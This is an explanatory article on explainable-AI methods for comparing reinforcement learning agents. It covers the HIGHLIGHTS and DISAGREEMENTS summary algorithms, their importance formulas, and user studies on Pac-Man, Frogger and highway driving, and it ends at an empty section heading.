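# Explaining how several AI agents decide differently

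## What comparing agents requires of an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how people can understand the decisions of AI systems. Most XAI methods explain one system at a time. They help a person see why a program refused a loan or why a car turned left, but the person has to compare systems without their help. A smaller group of methods compares two or more systems, so that a person can see where their decisions differ, why, and which system to rely on.

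A car buyer is choosing between two self-driving systems that got the same score in a road test. The test takes off one point for each minute lost and one for each hard stop. The first car lost ten minutes and never braked hard, while the second lost no time but braked hard ten times. Both lost ten points, but anyone who had ridden in both could tell them apart.

A finer score would not help the buyer much, because she has to decide for herself how much each quality matters. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that there is often no clear truth about which system is better, because some people want a car that values safety very highly and others will give up some caution for speed. The score is also an average over the roads in the test. Two systems can have the same average even if one drives badly in rain and the other at roundabouts, and the buyer's own roads may differ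 from those in the test. Developers have the same problem when a change to a training setting alters a system's behaviour unexpectedly. There is also hardly a score to consult before anyone has collected much performance data, and Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, want explanations that let people tell systems apart at that stage.

### The terms, on a tic-tac-toe board

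An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in an environment, such as a self-driving system or a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Suppose two tic-tac-toe programs, Centre and Corner, both play X and move first. Centre opens in the middle square and Corner in the top left. Neither makes a losing mistake, and tic-tac-toe is a draw when both sides play correctly, so both agents draw every game against a faultless opponent. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, both average zero against that opponent.

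The marks on the board at a given moment make up a state. An agent's policy, written π(s), is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state s. When s is the empty board, Centre's π(s) is the middle square and Corner's is the top left. For agents that act partly at random, π(s) gives a probability for each action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions an agent passes through over some period, such as a whole game or three moves from the middle of one.

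A Q-value, Q(s, a), is an agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. In tic-tac-toe the reward comes only at the end, so the Q-value of a square is an estimate of the final result after playing there. On the empty board the correct value of all nine squares is 0, since every opening leads to a draw with correct play. Trained agents seldom get these values exactly right. Suppose Centre estimates 0.02 for the middle and 0.01 for the top left, Corner estimates the reverse, and both estimate 0 for the other seven squares. Each agent takes the square with its highest Q-value, so Centre opens in the middle and Corner in the top left solely because their estimates for each of those squares differ by 0.01.

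Q-values are estimates, so they can be wrong. Amitai and Amir warn that two agents' Q-values may also be on different scales, because they depend on the learning algorithm and on how the developer specified the reward. An agent trained with 100 points for a win would have Q-values a hundred times larger than one trained with 1 point, even if both judged the situation the same way.

A local explanation gives the reason an agent took one particular action. For example, Centre played the middle-right square because O had two marks in the right-hand column and every other move lost. A global explanation describes how an agent behaves overall, such as that Centre opens in the middle and blocks whenever O threatens to complete a line. For most agents, nobody can check a global explanation against every state. Even tic-tac-toe has several thousand reachable boards, and a car on a public road is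 never in quite the same state twice. A global explanation therefore has to be selective. One common form is the strategy summary, a short selection of trajectories that shows a person how the agent behaves overall.

### How separate explanations can hide a difference

Suppose Centre opens in the middle and O replies in the bottom right. Centre takes the top left, and O takes the top right. Corner can reach the same board by another order of moves: top left, bottom right, middle, top right. Either way X now faces this:

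| X | · | O |
|---|---|---|
| · | X | ? |
| · | · | O |

X has to play the square with the question mark. That move has a value of 0, a draw. The other four empty squares each have a value of −1, because O then completes the column.

Now someone makes a summary of each agent separately and fills it with the states where the choice matters most. Amitai and Amir give one usual measure of how much a state matters, the gap between the best and the second-best Q-value:

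Im(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

The gap is 1 for both agents on the board above, but 0.01 on the empty board. Both summaries will therefore include this board, or others like it, and both will show the X going to the middle right. If the clips start from the third mark, they are identical. A local explanation of the move doesn't help the viewer tell the agents apart, because both block for the same reason. Although everything she has seen is accurate, she concludes that the two agents play alike.

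Amitai and Amir describe the general case, in which two high-quality agents may well treat the same states as the most important and take the same best action in them, so their summaries match even if their policies differ across much of the state space. This problem is therefore worst when both agents are good, which is also when their scores are likely to be close.

Summaries that do look different are not much better. If Centre's clip comes from one kind of position and Corner's from another, the viewer cannot tell whether the agents differ or whether the selection happened to catch them in different places, because she does not see both agents move on the same board. A disagreement state would help her. This is a state in which the two agents would choose different actions, such as the empty board here. An explanation that starts from it can be contrastive, which means that it explains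 why one thing happened rather than another, such as why Centre plays the middle where Corner plays the top left. But disagreement alone does not make a state worth showing. Here, neither agent's opening leads to a worse result than the other's against a faultless opponent.

The discussion so far treats the agents as alternatives, each acting on its own. Separate research explains agents that act together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises the work of a team, such as a group of search-and-rescue robots, in diagrams of which tasks come before which and which agents share them. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) explains moves in games such as Diplomacy, where players both cooperate and compete, partly by estimating what a move is worth to every player.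 This research has to explain how the agents influence one another, whereas comparing Centre and Corner means explaining what each would do in the same position, even if they play each other to find out which is stronger.

### What to ask the person

An explanation is supposed to help a person decide something, and Dodge and colleagues distinguish three kinds of decision. In acceptance testing, the person judges whether one agent is fit for its purpose. In comparison testing, she judges which of two agents is better. In ranking, she puts several in order. The car buyer might need all three. She may rule out one car, prefer one of two others, and want a second and third choice in case the first is too expensive or arrives late.

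Some of the three questions are much easier than others to use for testing whether an explanation works. Each needs a ground truth, an independently measured answer against which the experimenter scores people's judgements. This is hard to establish for acceptance, because somebody has to decide how good an agent must be to be acceptable, and a participant who sets a stricter standard has not made a mistake. It is easier to establish for comparison, because the experimenter can have the two agents play a thousand games and count the wins.

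The weakness of comparison is that each answer provides little information, because there are only two possible answers and a person who guesses is right half the time. If ten people each judge one pair by tossing a coin, the chance that eight or more of them are right is 56 in 1,024, a little over 5 per cent. Eight correct answers out of ten would look like a success for the explanation, but could be luck. Dodge and colleagues also point out that with a 50 per cent guessing rate, sound inference takes large samples.

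Six agents, by contrast, have 720 possible orders. A guesser has about a 0.14 per cent chance of finding the right one, and the chance that at least one of ten guessers finds it is about 1.4 per cent. The correct order of six agents carries log₂ 720, or roughly 9.5, bits of information, compared with 1 bit for the better of two. A wrong order is also informative, because a participant who swaps two neighbours has understood more than one who puts the worst agent first. This is why, in the ranking task, people order several agents from best to worst and the experimenter measures how far their order is from the true one.

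Asking a person to rank the agents prevents circular preferences, which can arise if an experimenter asks about each pair separately. Six agents make fifteen pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets of answers, of which only 720 are consistent orders. Each of the others contains at least one circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Ranking is harder for the participant and requires more from the explanation. She has to keep six agents apart in her mind, and two neighbours in the order may differ very little. Ranking also requires a single measure of quality. Centre and Corner tie on results against a faultless opponent, so by that measure the question of which is better has no right answer. The same is true of the two cars until the buyer decides how much a hard stop matters to her. An experimenter can still ask which agent has a certain habit, such as opening in a corner,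 and mark the answer right or wrong.

### Putting two agents on one screen

Whatever question a person has about the agents, how the display arranges them affects what she can notice. Michael Gleicher, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and his colleagues surveyed over a hundred visual tools for comparison and sorted them into three basic layouts, which designers can also combine. *Considerations for Visualizing Comparison* (Gleicher, 2018) describes the drawbacks of each layout.

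Juxtaposition places the items next to each other. For example, two otherwise empty boards appear side by side, one with an X in the middle and one with an X in the top left. Each picture stays whole and easy to read, but the viewer has to remember the first while looking at the second.

Superposition places the items on top of each other, as when a single board shows Centre's X in one colour and Corner's in another. Readers can see the difference at a glance. However, the items must be similar enough to share a space, and an overlay of many agents soon becomes cluttered.

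Explicit encoding shows the relationship itself. Subtracting Corner's Q-values from Centre's on the empty board gives +0.01 in the middle, −0.01 in the top left and 0 everywhere else, so the viewer doesn't have to compare the two agents' values. But the designer must know in advance which relationship is worth showing, and must first put the Q-values on a common scale. The original values are also lost. On the blocking board, the same subtraction gives 0 in all five empty squares, so the viewer can't tell whether both agents found the only safe move or both missed it.

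Designers favour juxtaposition. *Comparative Layouts Revisited* (L'Yi, Jo and Seo, 2020) reviewed 127 papers and found 245 examples, of which 106 used juxtaposition, 39 superposition, 38 explicit encoding and 55 a combination of layouts. Several of the reviewed papers call juxtaposition the least effective of the three layouts for comparison, especially when differences are small, so its popularity is probably due partly to how simple it is to build.

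However, only 15 of the papers reported quantitative user studies, and their results depend on the task. For finding the largest change between two bar charts, switching between the charts in an animation worked better than both ways of putting the bars side by side. For judging the correlation in each chart as a whole, two separate mirror-image charts worked better than either the animation or a single chart with interleaved bars. In another study, participants liked a chart of differences least when it was shown alone and most when it was shown with the original bars. Explicit encoding loses context, so this result suggests showing the difference together with the two originals.

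These findings concern static bar charts, so they apply only loosely to agents, which act over time. Tools for comparing movement are more relevant. *Motion Comparator* (2024), a system for inspecting robot motions, offers all three layouts, with overlays for subtle differences and explicit encoding for measuring them. *AnimationDiff* (2026) applies the same three to animated 3D characters. Agents add another difficulty because each action changes the state in which the next one is taken. On the empty board, one picture can show both X's. A move later, each agent may face a board that the other never reaches, and an overlay of the two games would combine marks that were never on the same board.

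## Separate video summaries of each agent

The simplest way to compare two agents is to make a short video of each and play the videos side by side. Full recordings take too long to watch, and much of what they show is uninformative, such as a self-driving car sitting in traffic for an hour. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced an algorithm that picks out the moments worth showing. Researchers still use it as a baseline. For example, *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries of agents against it.

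### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

The algorithm runs the agent through a number of simulated games, 50 in Amir and Amir's experiments. At each step it calculates the importance of the current state from the agent's own Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The result is large when the worst action would leave the agent much worse off than the best one. A motorway exit is important in this sense because missing it means a long detour, whereas missing a turn in a city grid usually means a short one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the measure to work by Clouse in 1996, and other researchers had already used it to decide when a teacher agent should advise a learner.

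The summary has room for five clips. Once it is full, a new state replaces the least important one there only if the new state is more important. A single frame would mean little to a viewer, so the algorithm saves 40 consecutive states: the important one, the 29 before it and the 10 after it. It then waits 50 steps before considering another state, which keeps the clips from overlapping. However, if a state with an importance of 60 is added and one with an importance of 90 follows 20 steps later, the algorithm skips the more important state.

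The five clips may also be very similar. In Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase him, and a power pellet lets him eat the ghosts for a short time. Suppose the summary holds four escapes from ghosts, with importances of 95, 90, 85 and 80, and one clip of Pac-Man reaching a power pellet, with an importance of 50. If another escape then occurs with an importance of 70, HIGHLIGHTS replaces the power pellet clip with it, and the summary shows five escapes.

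Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, finds the stored state most similar to the new one and compares the importance of only those two. If the most similar state is the escape with importance 85, the new escape does not replace it and the power pellet stays. The variant needs a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between the lists of numbers that describe them.

### Two formulas for importance

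Subtracting the lowest Q-value works badly when an agent has many actions and never seriously considers some of them. An agent that seldom tries an action learns little about its value, so the lowest Q-value may be arbitrary. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, met this problem when they moved from a simple Pac-Man with four moves to the Atari version with nine. Some of the nine overlap, since "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect, and two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions. Huber and colleagues subtracted the second-highest Q-value instead, which gives the formula used earlier for tic-tac-toe.

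The two formulas can rank the same states in opposite orders. Here are invented Q-values for two Pac-Man states:

| State | Up | Down | Left | Right | Highest − lowest | Highest − second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost close on the right | 100 | 98 | 95 | 10 | 90 | 2 |
| Power pellet just above | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

If a summary has room for only one clip, the original formula selects the ghost and the newer one selects the power pellet. The ghost clip shows only that the agent avoids one disastrous move out of four. The power pellet clip is more revealing because only one move is clearly best.

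But the newer formula can miss important states too. If the Q-values are 100, 100, 0 and 0, half the moves are far worse than the others, but the importance is zero because the top two values tie. Such ties are likely when actions overlap. For example, an Atari agent that values "left" and "up-left" equally would have a tie whenever it had to turn left, even if a lot depended on the turn.

Both formulas rely on the agent's own estimates. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may fail to recognise the states that a person would consider important. When someone compares a good agent with a poor one, the poor agent's video may therefore show less important states as well as worse play.

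### Whether the clips help people judge skill

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, so the experimenters knew which agent in each pair was better. They recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them pairs of videos with the score hidden. Participants chose which agent should play on their behalf and earned ten cents for each correct choice. Everyone judged all three pairs of agents with three kinds of video: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and the first clips from the agent's play.

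The odds of a correct choice (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. Amir and Amir attribute this to the two weaker agents being hard to tell apart with any video, and the weakest and strongest being easy to tell apart even with random clips. The first clips were particularly misleading about the weakest and strongest agents, probably because the strongest took risks early and viewers thought it would soon lose.

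A second experiment, with 48 new participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with the basic algorithm and random clips. This time the basic algorithm beat random clips on all three pairs. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on it only for the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high. Participants often explained this choice by saying that a ghost had caught the weaker agent in its video, or that the stronger one had eaten ghosts.

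Those comments also make the result look fragile. The random clips could vary between participants, but everyone seems to have watched the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of each agent. One well-chosen or lucky clip could account for much of the improvement, and adding more participants would not change that. The evidence that choosing clips by importance works better than choosing them at random is firmer, since it comes from both experiments.

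Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short video is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

### Adding saliency maps

A video shows what an agent does but not what information led to its actions. Huber and colleagues tried to show that information with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that contributed most to a neural network's output. Their technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and divides it among the units that fed into it, layer by layer, back to the pixels. The shares in each layer add up to the original Q-value. They laid the map over the video in green.

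They trained three Atari Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the normal game score, one received a reward only for eating power pellets, and one received the normal score with an extra penalty whenever a ghost ate it. The researchers then divided 133 participants into four groups, who saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps. As in the 2018 study, participants chose which of two agents should play for them. These are the average shares of correct choices:

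| | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 70% | 71% |

People who saw random clips without saliency maps did barely better than guessing. Choosing the clips by importance raised their accuracy by 16 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. Adding saliency maps raised accuracy by 11 points when the clips were random, a gain just short of significance, and by only one point when the clips were chosen by importance.

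The correct answer in this test was the agent with the higher game score. One of the three agents had learned only to eat power pellets, so participants had to judge it by a score it had not learned to maximize.

In another task, participants picked up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and the researchers scored their choices. Without maps, people scored 2.5 on average with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 1.5 with random clips. With maps, the averages were 2.55 and 0.73, so the maps did not make up for random clips in this task. The group with both maps and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV described the strategies best in writing, but this was only a trend. In a shorter 2022 account of the study, Huber and colleagues conclude that the clips helped people identify an agent's goals, such as power pellets, while the maps helped them notice that the agents relied on Pac-Man's own position.

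Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps helped so little because they are hard to follow in a moving video and because people who do notice them may not know what to conclude. One participant could not decide whether it was better for an AI to look around the board or to focus on a small area. When a program labels a photograph, a viewer only has to check that the map highlights the right object, but with an agent she also has to work out how the highlighted area affects its play over many moves.

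It is also unclear how well saliency maps explain an agent's behaviour. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) points out that researchers often used them for this purpose although little work had tested whether they were suitable. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with a different local explanation, which splits each Q-value into the parts that come from different rewards, such as pellets and ghosts.

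### Other reasons to show a moment

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) argue in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that choosing a summary's states by importance tends to select moments that represent an agent's best performance. They propose several other properties for choosing states, which they call interestingness elements and calculate from a record of the agent's experience.

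One is how often the agent visited a state. Frequent states show its usual behaviour, while infrequent ones may reveal situations it has barely learned to handle. Another is how consistently it acted there, which they measure by the evenness of its past choices:

evenness = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

Here p(a) is the share of visits on which the agent took action a, and N is the number of actions. An agent with four moves that always goes up in a certain state has an evenness of 0 there. If it goes up half the time and left half the time, the evenness is 0.5, and if it uses all four moves equally, the evenness is 1.

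Sequeira and Gervasio also look for local minima and maxima. A local minimum is a state that the agent values no more than any state it could reach next, so the agent is probably in trouble there. A local maximum is a state that it values at least as much as any it could reach next, such as reaching a goal. Finally, they look for the most likely sequence of actions from a minimum to a maximum, which shows how the agent gets out of trouble.

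Sequeira and Gervasio tested these ideas on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river, jumping across logs to reach a lily pad. A well-tuned agent reached level 4.6 on average. A second agent, High-vision, could detect cars from so far away that it became overcautious on the road, and it reached level 2.0. A third, Fear-water, learned never to enter the river because drowning carried a huge penalty, so it never got past level 1. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of summary, always with videos of all three agents side by side. The participants believed that the players were human.

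Participants rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers compared the pattern of ratings across the three agents with the levels they had reached and the lives they had lost. A score of 0 means that the patterns matched, and 1 means that they were as different as possible. Seven of the eleven summaries show the main results:

| Clips in the summary | Advanced levels | Needs help |
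|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent states | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Local minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| States with consistent actions | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| One sequence from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |

People who saw only frequent states judged accurately which agents could reach advanced levels, but very inaccurately which needed help. The opposite was true for people who saw only infrequent states, and a mixture worked for both questions. But variety did not always help. One clip of each kind led to poor judgements and the lowest confidence, while a single sequence led to good judgements and the highest confidence.

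Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that a summary should show both good and bad moments. On these two questions, however, clips of consistent actions did about as well as the mixture of frequent and infrequent states. The mixture had a clearer advantage when people had to say which part of the game each agent needed to practise. For High-vision, the mismatch was 0.63 with clips of consistent actions and 0.04 with the mixture. A summary can therefore help people rank agents correctly without showing them where a particular agent goes wrong.

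No summary worked well for the Fear-water agent. Participants thought it needed practice everywhere, when its problem was that it would not jump onto the logs. The scoring partly explains the poor results, because the researchers used the number of deaths in each part of the game as the correct answer. Fear-water never died in the river because it never went in, so participants who correctly said it needed practice there would have received a lower accuracy score.

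### When separate summaries are enough

Separate summaries can be enough when the agents differ greatly in skill and one can do something the other can't. The best Pac-Man agent in the 2018 study scored 69 per cent more than the worst, and its HIGHLIGHTS video showed it escaping ghosts and eating power pellets so that it could eat the ghosts. A viewer who sees this in only one of two videos has a good reason to choose that agent, even without seeing both in the same position. The clips still have to be suitable, since the first clips of the same two agents were misleading.

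When the agents are closer in skill, their videos may look almost the same, as Centre's and Corner's did in tic-tac-toe. Amitai and Amir warn that this can happen even when overall ability differs greatly, because some moments, such as reaching a goal or escaping danger, matter to almost any agent. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV doesn't solve this because it compares each clip only with other clips of the same agent, so five varied clips of one agent can still match five varied clips of another.

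Another remaining problem is that the clips show the agents in different situations. An agent that hunts ghosts in an open corner may look bolder than another agent that slips past two ghosts in a corridor, even though the second agent might also have hunted ghosts in that corner.

Amir and Amir suggest combining several agents' estimates of importance, so that the choice of a poor agent's clips would not depend only on its own Q-values. This could improve the choice of clips, but each agent would still play its own games and reach its own states. They also suggest that someone comparing two agents might learn more from states in which the agents act differently. Amitai and Amir later tested this idea with HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline.

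## Showing only the moments where two agents disagree

Amitai and Amir tested an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS against HIGHLIGHTS. It summarizes two agents together, whereas HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each one separately. DISAGREEMENTS puts both agents in the same simulated situations, finds the states where they would act differently, and shows what each would do next.

Formally, a state s is a disagreement state for agents with policies π₁ and π₂ if

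π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s)

The definition concerns only actions, so two agents that value a state very differently still agree there if they choose the same action. Because most environments have too many states to check, DISAGREEMENTS checks only those that come up while one of the agents is acting.

### How the algorithm finds disagreements

One agent is the leader and the other is the disagreer. Both always take the action with their highest Q-value. The algorithm then works as follows:

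1. Start a game and ask both agents for an action in the current state.
2. If the actions are the same, let the leader act and go on to the next state.
3. If they differ, save the state. Let the disagreer play alone for h steps and record each state it reaches.
4. Restore the saved state, let the leader take its own action there, and go on to the next state.
5. When the game ends, start another, up to a set number of games.
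6. Pair each of the disagreer's recorded paths with the path the leader took from the same state. Score the pairs and keep the best k.

In Frogger, Amitai and Amir set h to 5, k to 5 and the number of games to 10. Suppose the agents first disagree on move 12. The disagreer plays moves 12 to 16. The algorithm then puts the frog, cars and logs back where they were before move 12, and the leader plays that move. If the agents disagree again on move 13, the disagreer plays another five moves from there. A game of 100 moves with 30 disagreements therefore takes 150 extra simulated moves, but viewers don't have to wait for them because the program runs them before anyone watches the video.

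The algorithm then runs again with the roles swapped, because the leader's moves determine which parts of the game are played. For example, the Fear-water agent from Sequeira and Gervasio's study never entered the river. If it led, the summary could show the river only in the few steps that the disagreer played alone. If a better agent led, the game would reach the river often, and the summary could show what Fear-water would do there.

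### Deciding which disagreements matter

Two agents may disagree hundreds of times in ten games, so the algorithm has to rank the disagreements. It does this with the agents' Q-values, after putting them on a common scale:

Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

Here min Q and max Q are that agent's lowest and highest Q-values across all states, so its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In an earlier version of the paper, Amitai and Amir instead divided each Q-value by the largest absolute Q-value. An agent with values between 90 and 100 would then have scaled values between 0.9 and 1, and would have almost no influence on the ranking.

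An agent's value for a state is its highest Q′ there. The algorithm adds the two agents' values together:

V(s) = max Q′_L(s, a) + max Q′_D(s, a)

L stands for the leader and D for the disagreer. If s_L and s_D are the states they have reached h steps after the disagreement, the importance of the disagreement is

Im = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Amitai and Amir's last-state importance measure is high when one agent ends up in a state both agents consider good and the other ends up in a state both consider bad.

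Amitai (2023), in *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations*, illustrates a disagreement on a highway, where one car stays in the top lane and the other moves to the bottom lane. Suppose that ten steps later the leader is stuck behind a lorry in the top lane, while the disagreer has the bottom lane to itself. In this invented example, the leader's Q-values range from −20 to 80 and the disagreer's from 0 to 10:

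| Last state | Leader's Q | Leader's Q′ | Disagreer's Q | Disagreer's Q′ | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, behind the lorry | 10 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Disagreer, in a clear lane | 60 | 0.8 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The importance is |0.5 − 1.7| = 1.2, out of a possible 2. Without the common scale, the two totals would be 12 and 69, and the leader's estimates would account for 50 of the 57 points between them.

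Now suppose both cars come up behind a slow van in the middle lane. The leader overtakes on the left and the disagreer on the right. Ten steps later, either car would be back in the middle lane, the same distance ahead of the van. If V is 1.5 in that state, the importance of the disagreement is |1.5 − 1.5| = 0, because both choices lead to the same state.

A measure that looked only at the moment of disagreement could rank these two cases in the wrong order. The earlier version of the paper describes one called BetTY ("Better Than You"). It divides the Q′ of each action by the total for all the actions in that state and treats the result as the agent's confidence in that action. BetTY then adds up how much more confident each agent is in its own choice than in the other's. Suppose the leader's values behind the van are 0.8 for going left and 0.3 for going right, and the values of its five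 actions add up to 2. Its confidence is 0.4 in left and 0.15 in right, a gap of 0.25. If the disagreer has the same values with left and right swapped, BetTY is 0.5. In the lane example, suppose each agent gives its own choice 0.70 and the other's 0.65, with a total of 2.5. Each gap is then 0.02 and BetTY is 0.04, so it would rank the harmless overtaking far above the choice of lane.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) later ran into a similar problem when they adapted DISAGREEMENTS to a single agent in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. Their method, COViz, shows the result of the agent's chosen action next to the result of its second-best action. When they selected highway states by the gap between Q-values, the agent tended to return to its original path after the one forced action, so the two paths looked almost identical. They used last-state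 importance instead.

Last-state importance ignores everything that happens on the way to the last state, so a car that cuts in dangerously and then returns to its lane scores the same as one that never left it. It also depends on h. If h is ten and two paths rejoin after twelve steps, the algorithm may treat a temporary difference as a lasting one.

The highest-scoring disagreements may also resemble each other, so the algorithm leaves out some of them. Two clips can't begin or end in the same state, and they can share at most three states in Frogger and five on the highway. The algorithm also rejects a pair of paths if both agents are in the same state just before the end.

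Each Frogger clip covers ten states, five of them after the disagreement, and each highway clip covers twenty, ten of them after it. Both agents appear on one screen, one in a red rectangle and the other in a black one. The rectangles start in the same place and move apart. This technique, called superposition, works here because the clips are short and start from a shared state. Amitai and Amir slowed the Frogger videos down to make the two agents easier to follow.

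### Choosing the better Frogger player

Amitai and Amir trained three Frogger agents for their first experiment. The expert trained for 2,000 games and averaged about 110,000 points. The limited-vision agent also trained for 2,000 games but was worse at detecting cars, and it averaged about 55,000. The mid-range agent trained for 1,000 games and averaged about 50,000. All three could play reasonably well. An earlier test had shown that HIGHLIGHTS videos helped people compare Frogger agents with very different skills.

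The experimenters randomly divided 74 people from Mechanical Turk into two groups. One group saw a HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent. The other saw two DISAGREEMENTS videos of each pair, with a different agent leading in each. Every video had five clips, and participants could pause and replay them. For each of the three pairs, participants chose which agent they thought played better. They received $3, plus ten cents for each correct choice.

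People who saw DISAGREEMENTS did better on every pair. Amitai and Amir report the size of each improvement as a rank-biserial correlation. When answers are simply right or wrong, this equals the difference between the two groups' shares of correct answers:

| Pair | Gain with DISAGREEMENTS | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and limited-vision | 49 percentage points | 0.000016 |
| Expert and mid-range | 49 percentage points | 0.000017 |
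| Limited-vision and mid-range | 24 percentage points | 0.018 |

A gain of 49 points means the HIGHLIGHTS group was right at most 51 per cent of the time. So when one of the two agents was the expert, this group did no better than chance, even though the expert scored about twice as much as the other agent. In the 2018 Pac-Man study, people could use HIGHLIGHTS videos to tell apart agents with a smaller gap in scores. A large difference in score evidently doesn't guarantee that people will see it in separate videos.

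The participants' comments suggest why. Several thought the expert was indecisive, and one preferred the mid-range agent because it seemed to have a plan. Amitai and Amir trace this impression to a single clip in the expert's HIGHLIGHTS video, seen by everyone in the group, in which the frog leaps back and forth between logs. A different clip might have made HIGHLIGHTS look considerably better, so the 49-point difference is a poor estimate of how much DISAGREEMENTS would help with other agents. The result does show that one clip can badly mislead people who cannot see what another agent would have done in the same position.

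The two groups' videos also differed in more than the choice of moments. DISAGREEMENTS put both agents on one screen, played more slowly, and showed each agent in all ten clips, whereas the HIGHLIGHTS group saw five clips of each. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of all these differences. Finding out how much the disagreements themselves contribute would require showing the same ten moments in separate videos, or showing ordinary important moments with both agents on one screen.

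The result for the two weaker agents needs extra caution because their average scores differ by about 10 per cent and each average comes from only ten games. If a few lucky games put the limited-vision agent ahead, the answer that counted as correct might be wrong. The expert's lead is large enough that luck is unlikely to affect comparisons with it.

People chose much better with DISAGREEMENTS, but they were no more confident. They rated its explanations slightly more satisfying, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17).

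### Recognising different driving habits

The second experiment asked about habits, because the highway has no goal to reach and no agreed score. Amitai and Amir trained three agents to avoid collisions and gave each of them other rewards as well:

- ClearLane received rewards for driving fast and for keeping its distance from the vehicle in front.
- SocialDistance received rewards for keeping its distance from several of the nearest vehicles.
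- FastRight received rewards for driving fast and for using the rightmost lane, which is at the bottom of the screen.

Each of the 45 participants used both kinds of summary, in random order. They compared FastRight with SocialDistance and ClearLane with FastRight. For each pair, they answered two questions about which agent showed more of a certain trait. The experimenters determined the correct answers from the agents' rewards. The experimenters left out the third pair, ClearLane and SocialDistance, because both agents had learned to keep their distance.

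The one clear advantage of DISAGREEMENTS was that people judged FastRight and SocialDistance significantly more accurately with it than with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.014). This was mostly because they did so badly on one question with HIGHLIGHTS. By chance, every clip in SocialDistance's HIGHLIGHTS video showed it in the bottom lane. It had not been rewarded for driving there, but viewers had little way of knowing that.

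DISAGREEMENTS did worse on one question about ClearLane and FastRight, although not significantly (p = 0.187). In some of its clips, ClearLane had no other vehicles in its lane, so it drove faster than FastRight and seemed to give less weight to distance. Those clips were accurate, but a car with an empty lane can keep its distance at any speed, so they didn't show ClearLane's two rewards in conflict.

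The experiment does not establish Amitai and Amir's conclusion that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for conveying differences in behaviour. Finding no significant difference among 45 people does not show that the two methods are equally good, and the one significant difference depended on a coincidence in the baseline.

The ranking formula may also be less suitable for this task. Suppose FastRight values its own last state at 0.9 and SocialDistance's at 0.3, while SocialDistance values its own at 0.9 and FastRight's at 0.3. The two agents' values for each state add up to 1.2, so the importance is |1.2 − 1.2| = 0, because their opposite preferences cancel out. Taking the absolute difference for each agent first and then adding the results would give 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Summing the values suits Frogger better, because all the agents there want to reach the lily pads and differ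 in how well they manage it.

Most participants said the two kinds of summary were equally beneficial. More people found DISAGREEMENTS helpful and free of irrelevant information, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasing. Confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly here either.

The COViz study suggests that watching outcomes is not enough to work out an agent's priorities. Amitai and colleagues trained three highway agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right lane, then asked people which of two rewards each agent prioritised. In an experiment with 115 participants, people were right 42 per cent of the time when they saw video of the two outcomes, 45 per cent when they saw bars that explained an action by splitting the agent's Q-values by type of reward, and 64 per cent when they saw both.

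In a second experiment, 49 people tried all three displays. The combination again produced the most correct answers, but 26 people ranked it last, and 28 ranked the videos alone first. One participant called the combination too confusing. People's preferences are therefore weak evidence of which display helps them, and the lack of a favourite in the earlier highway experiment is also weak evidence of whether DISAGREEMENTS works.

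### When agents or simulators do not fit the method

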